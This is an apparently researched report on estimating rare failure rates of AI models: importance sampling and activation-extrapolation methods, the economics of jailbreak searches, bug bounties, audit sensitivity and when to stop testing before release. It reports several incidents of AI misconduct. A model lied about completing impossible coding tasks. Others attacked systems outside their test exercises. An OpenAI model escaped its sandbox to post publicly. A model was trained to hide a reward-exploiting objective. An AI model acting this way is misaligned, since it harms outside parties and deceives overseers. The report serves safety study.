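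Multiplying the probabilities of separate conditions is valid only if the conditions are independent. Matolcsi (2025), in *Low Probability Estimation*, imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property appeared in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts and the three were independent, all three would occur together in 8 prompts per trillion. But if one in 100 of the extremely untrue prompts also had the other two properties, the true rate would be 2 in a million, 250,000 times higher, and the sample would still have a 98% chance of containing no prompt with all three.

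Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, points out that this correlation is a fact about what people write, so examining the model can't reveal it. ARC answers, as Matolcsi describes it, that an estimate needs to include only the correlations the model has learned. Such an estimate might be enough to catch a model that misbehaves only when it receives a particular signal, but a developer couldn't use it to learn how often ordinary users will set off an accidental failure.

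### A test on small transformers

Wu and Hilton chose a problem small enough that they could check their answers. They used transformer language models with one, two and four layers, and had each model always choose its most probable next token. The rare event was the model choosing one particular target token. The inputs were strings of random tokens drawn from eight distributions, including hexadecimal digits, fragments of Python code, Spanish text, and "He screamed:" followed by capital letters.

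The researchers ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution to establish the true probabilities. They picked 256 targets with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and limited each estimation method to 2¹⁶ runs (65,536). With that many runs, plain sampling has a 48% chance of finding the most common target and a one-in-15,000 chance of finding the rarest.

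Two of the methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the target. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling uses the model's gradients to find which input tokens raise the target's logit (its score), and samples those tokens more often. It treats each input position separately. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high logit, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

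### Recombining ordinary activations

Wu and Hilton's other approach, activation extrapolation, can estimate the event's probability without an input that triggers it. The method records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to that activity, and calculates how often the distribution would produce the event.

Their main version is Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD). Just before these models choose a token, their activity consists of 512 numbers, called the final activations, which a fixed formula converts into a logit for every token. QLD works as follows:

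1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the final activations.
2. Rescale them so that their components are uncorrelated and vary by the same amount, which is called whitening.
3. Find the activation closest to the average that would make the model choose the target. This gives a direction.
4. Split each recorded activation into a, the part along that direction, and b, everything else.
5. Combine every a with every b to make n² synthetic activations.
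6. Take the share of these that would make the model choose the target.

Combining 65,536 recorded activations gives 4.3 billion synthetic ones, as many as the runs Wu and Hilton used to establish the true probabilities. First sorting the values of *a* avoids checking every combination, so the calculation takes little longer than it would for *n* samples.

Suppose the target requires an unusual a and an unusual b, each occurring once in 10,000 runs. If they are independent, they occur together once in 100 million runs. The 65,536 runs would contain six or seven of each, and combining them would produce about 43 hits among the 4.3 billion synthetic activations, which matches the true rate of one in 100 million. At the chat price, 4.3 billion tests would cost $54 million, compared with about $820 for 65,536.

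QLD depends on a and b being independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. If an unusual b were 100 times as likely whenever a was unusual, the true rate would be one in a million, and QLD would still give one in 100 million. The recorded runs would probably contain no case where both were unusual, so the error would go unnoticed. QLD also needs both parts to contribute to the event. If the event depended on a alone, recombining a and b would add no information.

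Both search methods beat QLD, and QLD beat the best constant guess, which Wu and Hilton used to represent plain sampling. A simpler extrapolation, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest one, barely improved on the constant guess. Of the two search methods, the one that treats tokens separately did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

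Matolcsi calls this a negative result for ARC's approach. However, every target had already turned up in the 4.3 billion runs. The experiment therefore shows that searching works better when examples are rare but can be found. It doesn't test the case that motivates looking inside the model, where examples are impossible to find by searching.

### How to score an estimate of one in a billion

Squared error, the usual way to score estimates, is useless for tiny probabilities. If the true rate is one in a billion and the estimate is one in 100,000, the estimate is 10,000 times too high, but the squared error is only about 10⁻¹⁰. An estimate of two in 100,000 for a true rate of one in 100,000 has about the same squared error, although it is only twice too high.

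Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio between the true probability, p, and the estimate, p̂:

loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

The loss is zero when the estimate is exactly right, and a tenfold error produces the same loss at every level of rarity. But p/p̂ grows without limit as the estimate approaches zero, so a single estimate of zero makes a method's average loss infinite. The search methods often gave estimates of zero for the rarest targets.

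To get round this, Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c to minimise the loss for each method and input distribution. This requires the true probabilities, which a developer testing a new model wouldn't have, so the scores reflect a correction that couldn't be made in practice.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (July 2026) propose a loss that needs no such correction:

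loss = p^(α−2) · ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The factor in front makes the loss for a given relative error about the same for rare and common events. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. The penalties are about equal at α = 1.5, and at higher values the penalty for underestimates is larger. Setting α to 2 and ε to 0 gives the Itakura–Saito loss.

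The next table compares the two losses when ε is negligible.

| Size of error | Itakura–Saito, estimate too low | Itakura–Saito, estimate too high | New loss at α = 1.5, either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.7 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 times | 94 | 3.6 | 16 |
| 1,000 times | 992 | 5.9 | 59 |

Under the Itakura–Saito loss, an estimate 1,000 times too high scores better than one 10 times too low, so a method can do well by overestimating.

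### Splitting inside the model

Parulekar and Liu also developed an estimator that applies splitting to the final activations instead of prompts. Its severity score is the gap between the target's logit and the highest other logit. The method alters typical activations step by step until the gap closes, at which point the model would output the target.

The new method keeps the altered activations realistic by comparing them with a distribution fitted to the model's activity on ordinary inputs. In tuning runs, a bell curve typically gave a loss about five times as high as a curve with heavier tails. The fitted distribution still treats the whitened components as independent, so the method makes an assumption similar to QLD's. The method can also reach activations that no text would produce.

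Parulekar and Liu tested the method on Wu and Hilton's models and input distributions. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting beat QLD and both search methods on the one-layer and four-layer models, and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD did better than splitting because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

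The best estimator therefore depends on how the developer will use the estimate. A developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to allow a release might prefer QLD, because it tends to overestimate the probability. Splitting might suit a developer who must pay for an investigation after every high estimate. But splitting's errors varied more from target to target, so QLD may be better for ranking suspected failures. A bias shared by all the estimates changes their order less.

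None of the methods was precise. The standard deviation of the errors across targets ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, so an estimate for a single target could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. A little of this error comes from the true values, which were themselves measured by sampling. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. Splitting also takes more computing than QLD because it alters the activations in many successive steps, although it doesn't need to rerun the whole model at each one.

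QLD and activation-space splitting both extrapolate from the final layer's activations on ordinary inputs. If the part of the network that recognises a trigger stays inactive on all those inputs, the final activations may contain no sign of it. Neither method would then detect the model whose trigger is the year 2032. Hilton says that the methods ARC hopes to develop would make much more use of the intermediate layers.

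### Can structure always match sampling?

ARC has since turned to a more general conjecture, the matching sampling principle, which holds that an algorithm that uses a network's structure can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. In ARC's formulation, the algorithm receives the network's weights and an "explanation" of their structure that is roughly no longer than the weights. The explanation is meant for a computer and may be incomprehensible to people. In about the time n runs of the network take, the algorithm should achieve a squared error no greater than the variance of the output divided by n, which is what n random samples achieve.

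An explanation could meet this standard by just stating the answer. To prevent this, ARC requires the algorithm to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

The algorithm also has to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it can't assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all 100 tested inputs, while a crude argument from its structure suggests an average of 0. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic algorithm would account for those 100 outputs but still assume an average of 0 for the rest, unless the explanation included a reason why the output should always be 1. This rule matters when a model behaves well in every test because it recognises tests. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the conjecture isn't yet a precise mathematical statement.

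ARC argues for the principle on the grounds that any large departure from what a simple calculation predicts must have a cause. If the calculation predicts that a circuit will output 1 half the time, but it does so 49% of the time, about 10,000 samples will reveal the difference. An algorithm given the cause, such as two parts of the circuit sharing an input, could predict the difference without running the circuit.

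An algorithm that only matched the accuracy of sampling would not help with rare failures. When a failure's probability p is below 1/n, an estimate from n samples has an expected squared error of about p/n, which is larger than the p² error from guessing zero. The conjecture's practical value therefore depends on whether ARC is right to expect that an algorithm able to match sampling on every network would greatly outperform it on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

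### Results on networks with random weights

The clearest success so far is on multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a set of weights and applies a fixed function to each result. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of such networks when the weights are random and the inputs follow a bell curve.

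Cumulant propagation starts with the mean and covariances of the inputs, which are known exactly, and calculates how each layer changes them, without running any inputs through the network. It can also track higher-order cumulants, which describe how far the activations depart from a bell curve. Tracking more of them makes the estimate more accurate in a wide network, but takes longer.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the method can reach a given small error faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. Experiments used a more common activation function and networks of width 256. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, and with four layers they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

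They also tested the method on rare events in which an output neuron's signal exceeds a high threshold. Using about as much computing as 5,695 samples need, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error of less than 30%. By the standard formula, plain sampling would need about 6 million samples for that precision, or roughly 1,100 times as many. The method continued to outperform the alternatives down to probabilities of nearly one in 57 million.

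A developer could also adjust a model's weights during training to reduce this estimate. The model could then learn to avoid a failure that had never occurred in any test. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this is because their accuracy guarantees hold only for random weights, and training makes the weights less random.

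ARC is running a public contest on random networks to find better algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, 2026). AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, says entrants may use any method, including sampling, although the organisers expect the best methods to avoid it. The networks in the first main phase have 32 layers, according to a blog post by jamesrahenry, whereas cumulant propagation began to struggle at eight.

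### From random networks to deployed models

Wu and Hilton's experiments used trained models, but the input tokens were independent of one another, unlike the human-written text a deployed model receives. Each event was also a single output token, which a developer could simply block, while deployed models fail over hundreds or thousands of tokens. Wu and Hilton suggest defining a more realistic failure by having a second model judge the first model's output. An estimator based on internals would then have to track probabilities through both models and every token in between.

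Matolcsi doubts that a failure's probability can be estimated without finding an example. Suppose someone gives ChatGPT ten random words from a dictionary. The probability that it writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you" depends on a vast number of unlikely stories that could lead to that ending. If the model can search the web, the probability also depends on what it would find.

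Even a perfect estimator would not help with some triggers. In one of Matolcsi's examples, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Any set of inputs a tester could write today would almost certainly not contain those factors, so a correct estimate of the failure's probability would be far too small to influence training. Hilton suggests that a tester might describe a distribution without being able to produce a sample from it, such as all inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros. This might work for the factors of RSA-2048, but only if the tester already suspected that trigger.

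Trained weights add a further difficulty, because someone has to find the explanation of their structure that the algorithm needs. Many cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights could hide a trigger in the same way, inspecting the finished model would not reveal it. ARC therefore plans to build the explanation during training, as the structure forms. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), Michael Winer writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign. He adds that ARC has spent little time on inputs from the real world. By late September, ARC had posted nothing newer about its research.

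The plan would also be expensive. ARC thinks that finding the explanation might take as much computing as training the model, and considers this well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the same money would buy 8 billion chat tests. If none failed, they would rule out failure rates above about one in 2.7 billion on the distribution tested. This comparison somewhat favors sampling, because one explanation could be used for many different failures. But for a single known failure on ordinary inputs, sampling might well be the better use of the money. The cost of an explanation would be easier to justify for failures whose triggers wouldn't appear in any affordable sample.

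## What does deliberate search find, and what does it cost?

A tester who suspects a failure can try to cause it instead of waiting for it to appear in a sample. A red team is a group of people who do this by acting as attackers, and an automated auditor is a language model that does the same. Both choose inputs that seem likely to cause failures, so they may find in a few hours a failure that would take millions of tests to find by plain sampling. But finding an example this way doesn't show how often the failure occurs.

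OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 contains a typical result. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave the model an impossible programming task, and the model lied about completing it in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. If one coding request in 1,000 is impossible in this way, about one request in 3,400 would end in such a lie. If only one in a million is impossible, about one request in 3.4 million would.

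Search and sampling can rank two models differently, and both rankings can be right, because the two methods test different inputs. In OpenAI's replays of ordinary coding work, the monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used the auditing tool Petri to simulate cybersecurity tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked systems outside the exercise more often than Sol did. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

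### Too rare to matter, or in the wrong place

Deliberate search finds some failures that would almost never happen in ordinary use. Suppose an auditor discovers a string of gibberish that makes a model misbehave, and users would type it by chance once in 10²⁰ messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that is about once in 110 million years. Fixing the failure would prevent almost no accidents, but it would protect against an attacker who typed the string on purpose.

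A search can also miss failures that do happen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It then found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had overlooked, in which Claude also had internet access.

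Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. But the first pass would have missed any misbehaviour that left no sign of internet access.

Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is lower mainly because the larger set adds transcripts in which this failure was unlikely or impossible, so neither is a useful failure rate.

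A test can also reveal a failure it wasn't designed to find. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to measure its skill, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

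### When people choose the inputs

People trying to cause a failure change D(x), the share of uses in which each input occurs, so the failure rate can rise even if the model stays the same.

Suppose an input makes up one in a billion messages and always causes a failure. At 2.5 billion messages a day, it causes two or three failures a day. If someone then posts it online and 10,000 people each send it five times a day, it causes about 50,000 failures a day, or one in every 50,000 messages. Even a perfect measurement of this input's failure rate, taken the day before the post, would be 20,000 times too low.

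The input doesn't have to work every time. If it succeeds once in 100 tries on average, an attacker who sends it 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Developers also have to block every way of getting a dangerous answer, because an attacker needs only one. If there are 100 ways and the developer has a 99% chance of blocking each, the chance of blocking them all is only 37%, assuming the outcomes are independent. An attacker may need many attempts to find one that still works, but other people can then copy it without searching.

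This calculation leaves out some advantages that developers have. They can search in private before release, with access to the model's internals, and block an attack for every user once they know about it. They can also watch for people who are still searching for attacks. OpenAI, for example, reviews accounts that reach certain risk thresholds and can suspend them. But these advantages mostly disappear when a developer releases a model's weights, since other people can then run the model without the developer's monitoring or later fixes.

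### How long does it take an expert?

The best public record of search costs comes from AISI, whose experts try to defeat the safeguards of new models before criminals do. They look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long the experts took to find one in each of two leading systems released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the team, gives times for different topics, and the GPT-5.5 system card adds a more recent figure. The costs in the next table assume that an expert charges $300 an hour.

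| Model and type of request | Expert time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, biological misuse | 10 minutes | $50 |
| System released six months later, biological misuse | Over 7 hours | Over $2,100 |
| One model, biological misuse | About 5 hours | $1,500 |
| Same model, other harmful requests | About 10 minutes | $50 |
| GPT-5.5, cyber misuse | 6 hours | $1,800 |

In the first two rows, the experts broke the earlier system with an attack that was already public, but they had to invent a new one for the later system. The increase in search time, about 40-fold in six months, therefore partly reflects the difference between copying an attack and discovering one. If someone published the seven-hour attack, the next person might need only minutes to use it, until the developer blocked it.

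The increase was also limited to topics that companies had worked hard to protect. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers that check for dangerous conversations. A developer can therefore make one kind of failure much harder to find without making the others any harder to find.

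Expert time is a rough measure of safety because the experts improve too. Davies says AISI's attacks have become more sophisticated each time defences have improved. A model that took seven hours to break in 2025 might take less time now. The figures also leave out the years the team had already spent building skills and tools that a beginner would lack.

AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system covered by its report, although the effort required has risen. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI's six-hour attack, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

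The newer *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, testers broke the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the same tests. An attacker who can choose between models will try the weakest one first, so stronger safeguards on one model may reduce that model's failures more than they reduce total harm.

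Even the most expensive search in the table, at $2,100, is cheap compared with sampling. At the earlier price of $0.0125 per chat test, the same money would buy 168,000 random tests, which would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of finding a one-in-a-billion failure.

### Paying only for results

A bug bounty pays outsiders only when they find a flaw, so most of the searching costs the company nothing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bounty that Anthropic ran on a version of Claude with extra safeguards. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours looking for one attack that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody succeeded, but the safeguards also blocked many harmless requests.

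In February 2025, Anthropic opened a more practical version to the public for a week, and 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000 in total, or about $15 per hour of searching, which is a twentieth of the assumed expert rate.

If successes arrive at random, the rule of three implies that the first result, 3,000 hours without a success, rules out only rates above one per 1,000 hours of similar effort. The public test produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, which is below that limit, so the two results are consistent even if the second version was no weaker than the first. A developer also can't judge a search by its total hours alone, because an hour from a casual participant is much less productive than an hour from AISI's team.

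### How much do AI testers save?

Developers now use computing power for much of this work. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million, as much as 3,500 hours of expert time.

Whether this is good value depends on what each method finds. Suppose an automated audit, consisting of a long conversation with the model and a verdict, costs $1. A developer could run 2,100 audits for the price of seven expert hours. The automated auditor is cheaper if it finds a comparable failure at least once in those 2,100 tries. It could lose that advantage on a well-defended model if it kept repeating attacks that no longer worked. Forecasts from small trials, like those Jones and colleagues used to divide a search budget, could help a developer decide when to switch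 methods.

The savings are clearer for reading transcripts. If Claude's review cost $0.10 per transcript, checking the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged in Anthropic's wider scan would have cost $920,000. Human review, at the earlier price of $5 each, would have cost $46 million. The first pass saved a similar amount, because having Claude read all 481 million transcripts would have cost $48 million.

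Attackers can use AI testers too. Cheaper searching therefore helps developers most if they search first, cover the routes attackers are likely to try, and fix what they find before release. If they do none of these, cheaper searching may just help attackers find the same failures sooner.

### What limits outside testers?

Time and access can limit a search even when testers have money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some outside testers had only days to study a new model, down from weeks. They often had to share one connection to the model with other testers, and usage limits prevented them from running large tests before release.

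Suppose three groups share a connection that accepts 100 requests a minute. In five days, each group can send 240,000 requests. If all pass, the group can rule out failure rates above one in 80,000 on the inputs tested. In three weeks, each group could send about a million requests and, if all passed, lower that limit to one in 336,000. The shorter deadline also leaves less time to understand a strange result and design a better test around it.

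Longer tasks add to the cost. AISI allowed GPT-5.5 up to 100 million tokens per attempt at breaking into a simulated company network, and performance was still improving with longer attempts. At the earlier price of $5 per million tokens read, an attempt that used the full allowance would cost at least $500, unless the tester got a discount for text the model had already processed. The model succeeded in one of ten attempts. Ten such full-length attempts would cost at least $5,000, and one success in ten is still compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

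Building realistic tests can cost more than running them. Chris Canal of the evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a harder cybersecurity benchmark would require unpublished vulnerabilities. These sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each, so a test with 20 of them could cost $2 million before anyone ran it.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said several of these problems arise because companies provide access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued that outsiders should test models during training, because a misaligned model could cause harm before its public release. Axios gives the example of OpenAI models that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing.

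### What does a failed search prove?

If a search finds nothing, the model may be safe or the search may be weak. The search's sensitivity, s, is the probability that it would find a flaw if one existed. If the chance of a flaw was π before the search, the chance after finding nothing is:

π(1 − s)/(1 − πs)

A developer can measure sensitivity by planting known flaws and asking auditors who don't know about them to search. Software engineers call this error seeding. The next table assumes a 10% chance of a real flaw before the search. The last column gives how many planted flaws auditors would have to find, without missing any, to show with 95% confidence that their sensitivity is at least the sensitivity in that row.

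| Sensitivity | Chance of a real flaw after a failed search | Planted flaws to find without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 2 |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5 |
| 90% | 1.1% | 29 |
| 99% | 0.11% | 299 |

The last row applies the same rule of three to missed flaws. Planting a flaw may require retraining a model, so these tests cost much more than chat responses. If each flaw took $5,000 to plant and audit, showing 90% sensitivity would cost $145,000 and showing 99% would cost about $1.5 million.

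In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score models' answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then looked for anything wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data discovered the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, like most outside testers of commercial models, did not discover it.

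In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same model to an automated auditor, which identified the hidden objective in 13% of its investigations. When another agent combined the findings of many investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. That is a modest gain, since just four independent investigations, each with a 13% chance of success, would have a 43% chance of at least one success. The investigations may have tended to miss the same things, or the agent combining them may have rejected some correct answers.

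A second auditor, designed to look for a wide range of problems, found seven of ten planted behaviours. Because the sample is so small, its true detection rate for similar behaviours could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

Auditors may find real flaws less often than these figures suggest. In an exercise, they usually know there is something to find, and researchers can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of. If some models had no planted flaw, auditors could no longer assume there was one to find, and researchers could measure how often they raise false alarms. This wouldn't show whether auditors could find a kind of flaw nobody had thought of.

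Known incidents can also serve as planted flaws. Anthropic's wider scan found all four break-ins the company already knew about. If the four were independent, this would show a sensitivity of at least 47% with 95% confidence. But all four happened in tests built by the same outside company, with the same kind of configuration error, and Anthropic designed the scan after finding them. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the scan would detect other kinds of misbehaviour.

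Doubts about sensitivity were central to METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models. The argument relies partly on the company's own alignment tests and on its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to produce misalignment. The report acknowledges that misalignment limited to certain situations may be harder to find than the company expects.

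Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Limited capabilities will provide less reassurance as models improve, even if searches continue to find nothing.

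METR had raised a similar concern in March, when it disagreed with Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may only show that training taught the model to do well on them.

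Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto or redact their review, although it made no redactions. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in mid-October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors, and kept no veto over their risk analysis. With such access, outside evaluators could measure the sensitivity of a company's searches directly, for example by hiding known cases of misbehaviour among the transcripts its monitoring system checks.

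## How much testing before release is worth paying for?

A developer can always run more tests, so it has to decide when another one isn't worth the money. The break-even model below is an illustration created for this report, not a published result. It puts a price on harm, which is reasonable when the harm is a corrupted spreadsheet but much less reasonable when it is a death.

Let c be the cost of a test, N the number of uses after release, H the harm from one failure and p the failure rate. Finding the failure by plain sampling costs c/p on average. If nobody finds it, it causes Np failures and NpH of harm. Searching therefore pays when NpH is greater than c/p, which gives:

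p > √(c/(NH))

The next table uses the earlier prices of $0.0125 per chat test and $5 per agent run.

| Deployment | Uses (N) | Harm per failure (H) | Rarest failure worth finding | Cost of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, small | 100 million | $1,000 | 1 in 2.8 million | $35,000 |
| Chat, large | 10 billion | $1,000 | 1 in 28 million | $354,000 |
| Chat, very large, with graver failures | 1 trillion | $1 million | 1 in 9 billion | $112 million |
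| Agent | 100 million | $10,000 | 1 in 450,000 | $2.2 million |

The second row matches the earlier example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million uses. At $1,000 per failure, it would do $1 million of harm, and finding it would cost $125,000.

Because of the square root, better testing methods lower the threshold slowly. A method that needs k times fewer tests lowers it by a factor of √k, so the 20-fold saving at the top of Angell and colleagues' range makes it worth searching for failures up to about 4.5 times as rare. Likewise, a failure that does 100 times as much harm is worth searching for if it is up to ten times as rare.

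In plain sampling, each test can reveal any kind of failure, so the cost of testing is spread across all of them. In the earlier example, failure rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with ten kinds of failure for every factor of ten. For 10 billion uses and $1,000 of harm per failure, the total of testing costs and remaining harm is lowest after 59 million tests. At that point the developer has spent about $740,000 on testing and can expect about $740,000 of harm from kinds it hasn't found. With this spread, the remaining harm halves each time the number of tests doubles, so the developer should keep testing until it has spent as much as the harm it still expects.

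### Waiting for users to find it

After release, users find failures by suffering them. If someone notices each occurrence with probability d, about 1/d failures happen before the developer learns of the problem. Searching before release is cheaper than waiting for this when c/p is less than H/d, or:

p > cd/H

If each failure does $1,000 of harm and people notice one in ten, the threshold is one in 800,000. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of uses, because a bigger service reaches its first noticed failure sooner but has no more failures before then. It does have more failures while the developer prepares a fix. The next table applies this to the one-in-10-million failure, assuming the fix takes a week.

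| | 10 billion uses a year | 2.5 billion uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| Failures up to the first one noticed | 10 | 10 |
| Failures during the week's repair | 19 | 1,750 |
| Harm from waiting | $29,000 | $1.76 million |
| Cost of finding it before release | $125,000 | $125,000 |

At ChatGPT's 2025 volume, searching before release is much cheaper than waiting. But if the developer could block the failure within an hour, only about ten failures would occur during the repair, and waiting would cost about $20,000. Being able to block failures quickly can therefore replace a good deal of testing.

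This reasoning doesn't hold when nobody notices the failure. Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, such as a flat tyre on the road, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare in the boot. The engineer writing for MIRI gives the example of a refinery valve that sticks open and causes no trouble until someone urgently needs to close it. Subtly wrong medical advice from a model may be a hidden failure too. If people notice one case in 100,000, the developer will probably never learn of a failure that happens 1,000 times.

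It also breaks down when even one failure is too many, because nobody can notice a failure before it happens. Some actions are hard to undo, as a harmless case shows. During an internal test, an OpenAI model was told to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the technique, and six successive record-breaking entries in a public contest cited it. If the model had published instructions for a weapon, deleting the post would have done just as little to stop them from spreading.

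For a failure that causes $1 trillion of harm over a trillion uses, the first formula would justify spending $112 billion on a search. No developer would pay that, and none could compensate the victims if it skipped the search. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) describes a standard model of software testing that covers such cases. In that model, not using the system is the cheapest policy when repairing faults after release costs far more than the system is worth.

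### When to ship software

Software researchers have studied the same trade-off for decades. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains a rule that Dalal and Mallows published in 1988. Suppose each remaining bug has the same small chance, μ, of turning up on any day of testing. A day of testing costs f, including the cost of delaying the release, and fixing a bug after release costs L more than fixing it before. Another day of testing is worthwhile if the expected savings from finding bugs before release exceed f, so the developer should stop when about f/(Lμ) bugs remain.

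In a simulated example with 1,250 bugs, finding a bug early saved a fifth of the cost of a day's testing. The rule ended testing after 82 days, with 989 bugs found and 261 left. If finding a bug early had saved the cost of a full day's testing, the rule would have left about 52 bugs. The assumption that all bugs are equally easy to find fits poorly with the IBM faults described earlier, whose rates differed by factors of thousands.

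Dalal and Mallows assumed that testing stops at release. Roy and Bagchi (2004), in *The Development, Testing, and Release of Software Systems in the Internet Age*, let it continue after release, and found that the cheapest plan in their model always includes this later testing. The number of bugs left when testing ends doesn't depend on the release date. Jiang, Sarkar and Jacob (2012), in *Postrelease Testing and Software Release Policy for Enterprise-Level Systems*, also found that continued testing lowers the total cost. Compared with stopping at release, the best plan with continued testing releases the software earlier and with more undetected bugs, but customers experience fewer failures.

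A developer of language models could likewise launch after searching for the more common failures, and then keep searching for the rarer ones. But Roy and Bagchi treat the cost of distributing a patch as negligible, and retraining a model costs more than sending out a patch. They also expect users to find bugs more slowly than testers do, while users of a popular chatbot can send more prompts in an hour than the whole test budget covers.

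Commercial incentives push in the same direction. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) shows that a larger market encourages a company to release buggier software and repair it later, because the company pays for a patch once however many customers use it. Even so, a monopolist in the paper's model releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. The paper's 2003 version adds a competitor, and the company with the more valuable product then releases earlier than a monopolist would.

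### Doubts, failed fixes and other people's losses

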